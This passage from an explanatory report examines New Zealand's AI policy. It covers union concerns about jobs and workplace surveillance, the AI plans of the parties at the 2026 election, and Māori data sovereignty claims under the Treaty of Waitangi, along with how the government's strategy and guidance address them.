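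Olivia Erdelyi, a law lecturer and signatory, argued that legal uncertainty was already keeping AI use in New Zealand below its best level. Ministers also blamed uncertainty but thought that promising few rules would resolve it. Which approach would raise adoption more is a factual question that the surveys Collins cited do not answer. Lensen's complaint that the strategy puts economic growth above social good is about values, so better data on adoption would not settle it.

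### Jobs and surveillance

The New Zealand Council of Trade Unions is mainly concerned with how employers use AI. In its *Workers must be at the centre of all AI policy* (2026), its president, Sandra Grey, objected to large-scale redundancies, unacceptable monitoring of workers and firms that force staff to use AI that is not up to the job. She accused the government of failing "to put in place any protections for working people".

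Under older laws, employers must act in good faith and consult staff before making them redundant, and the Privacy Act covers surveillance at work. But employment law does not generally stop a company from replacing a job with software if it has a genuine business reason. Ministers and unions could therefore agree about what the law requires and still disagree about whether it is fair. How many jobs AI is displacing is a factual question, but Grey gave no figures. The workforce monitoring planned in Reti's Cabinet paper could help to answer it.

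The Spinoff's *If AI is about to upend everything, where's all the AI policy?* (2026) reported that Willis planned to cut another 8,700 public service jobs and hoped AI would help make up for the lost staff.

### The parties' plans in 2026

AI policy became an election issue late. At the start of August the only party with a policy was the Greens, who wanted a one-year pause on consents for new data centres. Australia had announced an Office of AI in July, and Lensen told The Spinoff that a New Zealand equivalent would be an easy, low-cost step. Gehan Gunasekara, a privacy law scholar at the University of Auckland, said there was a precedent, because New Zealand set up the Privacy Commissioner's office in 1991, two years before its full privacy law took effect. He thought the current approach was producing "ad hoc legislation about whatever might win votes".

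Labour published its plan on 9 September. The law firm MinterEllison found that it drew heavily on Australia's (*Labour unveils AI Action Plan*, 2026). Labour's technology spokesperson, Reuben Davidson, could not say what it would cost, according to RNZ's *Labour promises to set up AI regulator, copyright rules if elected* (2026), though the party planned to set up its Office of AI using existing resources. The Greens followed with a broader plan on 12 October, while National stood by the 2025 strategy.

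| Issue | National | Labour | Greens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central body | No AI office; departments share the work | An Office of AI in the prime minister's department | An office in the same department, growing into an independent AI Commission |
| Law | Keep the current approach | Review how privacy, consumer and employment law apply to AI; ban non-consensual deepfake pornography | Label AI-generated content; audit high-risk algorithms; create a right to challenge AI-assisted government decisions |
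| Data centres | Must bring new, reliable power | Must secure renewable power, pay connection costs and use water efficiently | Must add renewable power to cover all their use; environmental assessments for the largest |

Labour accused National of relying too much on existing law, but its own plan did not include a standalone AI Act. The plan promised a "proportionate approach to regulation", close to the wording ministers had agreed in 2024, and its proposed review resembles the analysis Webster had been waiting for. The two main parties were closer on legislation than their campaigns suggested, and differed more over whether the government should have a central office looking for gaps in the law.

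Seymour, who is also the regulation minister, replied that AI was already subject to regulation. He cited his ministry's guidance to departments on using AI safely, and told RNZ that New Zealand had an online safety regulator in the Department of Internal Affairs, "called NetSafe". Netsafe is in fact an independent charity that handles complaints under the Harmful Digital Communications Act and cannot impose penalties. Seymour did want someone in government to monitor developments overseas.

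### After the election

New Zealand voted on 7 November 2026. The final count gave the governing coalition 65 of 130 seats, one short of a majority (News.at, *Rechte Regierung verliert Mehrheit in Neuseeland*, 2026). National and its allies need the centrist Opportunity Party to form a government, according to The Irish Times' *Ruling coalition fails to win majority in New Zealand election* (2026).

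Talks were still under way on 6 December, when Luxon named acting ministers to cover for five departing colleagues, including Willis. He said the arrangement would last until a new government took office (1News, *Luxon steps in as acting finance minister as five ministers depart*, 2026). Simmonds was not among the five, but the lasting appointments to the science and digitising government portfolios depend on the talks.

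In the same week, Pennington (2026) reported in *MBIE abandons AI policy in same month AI expansion recommended* that MBIE had stopped work on an AI policy in March. This appears to have been a policy for the ministry's own use of AI, not the national strategy. Staff had raised concerns about governance and risk assessments, and MBIE did not tell them it had dropped the work.

The 2024 and 2025 decisions still stand and will remain national policy unless a new Cabinet changes them. An election does not cancel a Cabinet decision, and by convention a caretaker government avoids making significant new decisions where it can.

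## Māori data, the Treaty of Waitangi and the strategy

The laws that ministers rely on mostly protect individuals, such as a shopper whose face a camera scans or a customer whom a chatbot misleads. Many Māori also claim that their communities should have authority over information about them, even when it identifies no individual. Existing law does little to support this claim.

### The Treaty and the claim to Māori data

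The 1840 Treaty of Waitangi has Māori and English versions, which differ. In Article 2 of the Māori text, te Tiriti o Waitangi, the Crown promised Māori tino rangatiratanga, roughly full authority, over their lands, villages and taonga. Taonga are treasured things, and can be intangible, like the Māori language. In the English text, the Crown instead promised Māori possession of their lands, forests, fisheries and other property. Courts generally enforce the Treaty only where Parliament has written it into a statute. The Waitangi Tribunal investigates alleged breaches but can usually only recommend a remedy.

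The claim over data extends Article 2 to digital information. *Māori Data and AI*, the government's guidance for businesses on data.govt.nz, defines Māori data as digital or digitisable information or knowledge that is about or from Māori, including their language, culture, resources and environments. It therefore includes mātauranga Māori, the knowledge Māori have inherited from their ancestors. Māori data sovereignty is the right of Māori to collect and own this data and to choose who uses it. Many Māori see their data as belonging to their whānau (extended family), hapū (clan) and iwi (tribe) as well as to themselves.

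Parts of the government accept that data can be taonga. The foreign ministry reads Article 2 that way in its *Maori Data Governance Strategy*. But this doesn't settle how far Māori authority over data should extend. The official definition of Māori data covers both a tribe's sacred genealogy and a Māori customer's delivery address, and the case for tribal control is much stronger for the genealogy.

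### Recordings of te reo Māori

Te Hiku Media, a charitable media and technology organisation, built a speech recognition model that can transcribe te reo Māori with 92% accuracy, according to the strategy MBIE published. It uses the model to run Kaituhi, a bilingual transcription service. In its May draft, MBIE also said that Te Hiku had used "ethically sourced" archival footage and audio.

Suppose an overseas company that wants to sell a rival service copies thousands of hours of old te reo broadcasts from the internet and trains a model on them without asking anyone.

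The Privacy Act protects information about identifiable people, generally only while they are alive, and many of the speakers in an old archive have died. A living speaker could complain, but only about the use of her own recording, and the model mostly contains statistical patterns drawn from all the speakers. Copyright might help whoever owns the recordings, but that could well be a broadcaster rather than the speakers' iwi. The protection also eventually expires, and nobody holds copyright in a language. Discrimination law would matter if the service treated Māori customers worse than others, but it might treat them just as well.

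The company might therefore owe something to a broadcaster but nothing to the speakers' iwi. A supporter of Māori data sovereignty would object that the iwi had no say in how their taonga were used and received none of the income. Existing law offers little answer to this objection because it gives remedies to individuals and owners, and the claim belongs to a group. Privacy law can take some account of groups. For example, the Privacy Commissioner required organisations to weigh the cultural effects of biometric scanning on Māori. But the organisations make that assessment themselves, and an iwi cannot refuse the scanning.

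A collective right would be difficult to write into law because several iwi may have ties to the same recording and disagree about its use, and because te reo is an official language that anyone may learn and speak. An organisation such as Te Hiku can avoid some of these problems by holding recordings itself and deciding who may use them, but it can't stop a competitor from training on other people's recordings.

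Te Hiku also doesn't fit well as an example for a strategy about adopting AI, because it built its own model. Building a model gives an organisation more control over the data than buying a foreign product does.

### What ministers and officials wrote

In her 2024 Cabinet paper, Collins accepted that the Crown "may have" Treaty obligations arising from the development and use of AI, but did not say what they might be. She had recently met the Data Iwi Leaders' Group, which works on data issues for iwi, and was pleased at how readily it had taken up AI. She saw a "common acceptance" that the danger for Māori was being left out of the better services AI could bring. She left consultation with iwi and Māori to individual agencies, "as relevant for their activities".

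The paper gives only Collins's impression of the meeting, and that impression concerns access to AI, not control of data. Iwi leaders may want both access and control. Sixteen months later, the group's working arm called for new safeguards.

Treasury officials were less tentative than Collins. In a July 2024 note quoted in B2B News' *Treasury put Treaty obligations on the balance sheet*, they warned that generative AI "may cut across Māori data sovereignty" and create a risk of commercial exploitation. They also wrote that the Crown has a duty to actively protect Māori interests in taonga, including language and knowledge.

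Reti's 2025 Cabinet paper, also released by MBIE, has no section on the Treaty. He did list Te Puni Kōkiri, the Ministry of Māori Development, among the agencies officials had consulted, and noted that a Māori advisory panel had contributed to the AI Forum's views.

The published strategy does not name the Treaty, but it includes a case study on Māori cultural intellectual property. In it, MBIE officials wrote that mātauranga Māori and Māori data are "both considered taonga". They identified a risk of misappropriation and lost data sovereignty, especially when developers train models on cultural knowledge without consent. They described the problem partly in the Treaty's own terms, but did not acknowledge that the Crown might have a duty to address it.

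They left most of the answer to Te Puni Kōkiri, and its task became vaguer between the drafts and the final text.

| Version | Te Puni Kōkiri's work | Purpose | Action listed for 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBIE, April draft | "Developing" domestic and international policy | Address regulatory barriers to commercialising cultural IP, and ensure that the benefits return to Māori and the country | Develop policy on the use of cultural IP in AI |
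| MBIE, May draft | "Developing" domestic and international policy | Same as April | Same, with Te Puni Kōkiri named as responsible |
| MBIE, published strategy | "Exploring ways" to act | Support appropriate use of cultural IP and prevent commercial misappropriation | None |

The final version is better in one respect, because it makes preventing misappropriation an explicit aim, while the drafts were mostly about helping Māori profit from cultural IP. But the ministry is only "exploring ways" and has not promised a policy. MBIE also dropped the date and the aim of returning benefits to Māori.

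MBIE kept its profile of Te Hiku but cut the description of the recordings as ethically sourced, which was the detail most relevant to consent. The published text does mention "the importance of Indigenous data sovereignty" in a profile of KIWA Digital, an Indigenous-owned company that makes language and media software.

### The consultation

The Māori panel that Reti mentioned is the Kāhui Māori Atamai Iahiko of the AI Forum, an industry body. Its role is to advise the forum and explore AI's effects on Māori, according to AI Forum NZ's *Kāhui Māori Atamai Iahiko*. Its members come from companies such as Spark and the bank ANZ, and from start-ups, universities and the health sector. It can offer expert Māori views but has no mandate from iwi.

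The panel's feedback on the strategy is dated 20 April 2025. The panel agreed to the release of this feedback, and MBIE listed it as "released in full" in its September letter to Lensen.

Someone also proposed a Māori AI Governance Board, which would set ethical and cultural guidelines and oversee the implementation of Māori data sovereignty. The proposal is known from a summary of feedback that MBIE (2025) produced with Copilot in August, six weeks after it published the strategy. An official had told Copilot to remove agency names, and the summary does not identify who suggested the board, though it may have been the panel.

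The same summary includes calls for more emphasis on Māori data sovereignty and Treaty obligations, and a suggestion that New Zealand could stand out internationally by leading on Indigenous data sovereignty. It does not show how many people supported each idea. The published strategy has no Māori governance board.

### Lensen and Taiuru

When the strategy came out, Lensen complained to the Science Media Centre that it did not mention the Treaty, "not even once". He thought Māori faced particular risks because most modern AI comes from overseas and reflects Western values. He asked how the strategy could contain no guidance on validating and refining, for example, an American AI system for healthcare to suit New Zealand's population.

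His example is persuasive, but it is mainly about accuracy. A hospital could test the system on Māori patients, find that it worked well, and still send their data overseas without asking any iwi. MBIE could also have named the Treaty in the strategy without requiring any testing.

Karaitiana Taiuru (Ngāi Tahu, Ngāti Kahungunu, Ngāti Toa), who chairs the AI Forum's Māori panel, disagreed with Lensen's assessment. He acknowledged that no headings were devoted to the Treaty, but counted "tens of references" to Māori, Māori data and cultural considerations across the strategy documents. He told the Science Media Centre that together they offered "a fair and representative consideration of Māori with AI". He added that strategies often leave out the legal instruments that protect Māori rights, but that these still apply. The Data and Statistics Act 2022, for example, has a Treaty clause. Stats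 NZ, the official statistics agency, and the Department of Internal Affairs also have data agreements with iwi leaders and have committed millions of dollars to partnerships.

Less than three weeks later, Taiuru noted in his slides for a university seminar, *Developments, cultural appropriation/taxation with Māori in AI and Data Governance* (2025), that the strategy mentioned neither the Treaty nor Māori data sovereignty principles. He described the omissions more bluntly than before, but didn't contradict his earlier view that the substance of the documents and the surrounding law made up for them.

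Existing law helps less with private companies, the main audience for MBIE's strategy. Taiuru's slides list five statutes that deal with the Treaty and data, covering education, official statistics, health, digital identity and customer data. These statutes apply mostly to public bodies or particular sectors, and are unlikely to cover the overseas company that copied the te reo broadcasts.

Even public bodies vary widely in how they treat Māori data. Taiuru sent information requests to 39 of them and found that 24 had a data strategy or policy, and 16 of those recognised Māori and Treaty rights. Twenty-eight allocated no staff time to Māori data. Iwi themselves also face practical problems in controlling their data. Of 85 iwi web domains Taiuru examined, 62 hosted both email and website content overseas, including membership databases.

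Parliament can also change the Treaty clauses that Taiuru relies on. In mid-2026 the Human Rights Commission, an independent public body, warned that the government's proposed review of Treaty clauses could create legal confusion, according to Tukaki (2026) in *Human Rights Commission Warns Treaty Clause Changes Could Create Legal Confusion*. Taiuru's argument would be weaker if the review led Parliament to weaken clauses in the data statutes.

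### Guidance and proposals for Māori data

Businesses can use the data.govt.nz guidance. Te Kāhui Raraunga, the working arm of the Data Iwi Leaders' Group, launched a framework for government agencies in October 2025 (RNZ, *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data*, 2025). The most recent of the three main documents is the Human Rights Commission's *AI and Digital Technologies*, published in August 2026. None of the three creates new legal duties.

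| Document | Main requests | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance for businesses (data.govt.nz) | Identify Māori data, involve Māori early, avoid training AI on their data without explicit permission, and plan how to stop using a harmful tool | No, businesses can ignore it |
| Te Kāhui Raraunga's framework (RNZ) | Monitor for bias, publish a register of government algorithms, set up an independent monitoring body and write an AI policy for the whole government | No, agencies choose whether to adopt it |
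| Human Rights Commission report | Base AI governance on human rights and the Treaty, include Māori in decisions, and plan digital infrastructure for the whole country | No, though existing human rights law binds the government |

Under the business guidance, the company with the te reo recordings should clearly have asked permission. The guidance is harder to apply to the heat-pump company with a chatbot. Its definition of Māori data is broad enough to include an address typed in by a Māori customer. Officials advise businesses without Māori partnerships to look for ways to create them, which is demanding for an eight-person company that wants to answer questions after hours. They accept that many firms lack the capacity and tell them to start where they can. They also describe the guidance as high-level and expect more detailed guidance to replace it.

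Te Kāhui Raraunga directs its main demands at the government, including an overhaul of the Algorithm Charter, under which agencies commit to using algorithms fairly and transparently. Kirikowhai Mikaere, the organisation's lead technician, told RNZ that people had provided data without really giving permission for its use in AI. She wanted them to know to ask for prior consent, and said that Māori data sovereignty was "really not about restriction".

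Agencies may be slow to adopt the framework. Taiuru found only three government organisations trying to use Te Kāhui Raraunga's earlier data governance model, and one of them said it largely did not apply to its work. He argued that the common Māori data models do not work outside academic publications, and that researchers often lead them without enough accountability to Māori communities. In his view, the most successful models in government fit into an agency's existing data governance and draw on experts in both data and tikanga (Māori custom). Māori advocates therefore disagree about method as well as strategy.

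Leaving the matter to agencies has produced mixed results. The national museum, Te Papa (2025), recognises Māori data governance and sovereignty in its AI policy. The Ministry for Regulation (2026), which Seymour oversees, used no specific Māori expertise to write or review its AI guidance for regulators. Its officials said they had pointed readers to other resources and avoided areas led by agencies such as Te Puni Kōkiri. This division of labour is sensible if Te Puni Kōkiri produces the detailed advice, but the strategy commits it only to exploring the issue.

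The Human Rights Commission (2026) partly agrees with ministers, although it calls for a Treaty-based approach. Its announcement said that New Zealand did not need to start from scratch, because human rights protections, domestic law and international standards already provided strong foundations. It also counted the Treaty among those foundations. Dayle Takitimu, who leads the Commission's work on Indigenous rights, said that Māori have the right to determine how others collect, use and govern data about their communities. Ministers have not accepted that right in either AI decision.

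Sophie Bradwell-Pollack, an adviser at the commission, acknowledged that New Zealand could not necessarily control how overseas companies build AI, but thought it could still decide how people use and govern the technology locally, with iwi and hapū as partners. 1News' *HRC calls for human rights-centred, Te Tiriti-based approach to AI* also quoted a spokesperson for Paul Goldsmith, the minister for digitising government, who said that Goldsmith would consider the recommendations "in due course" and that the government would table a response in Parliament. The government does not appear to have tabled one by early December 2026.
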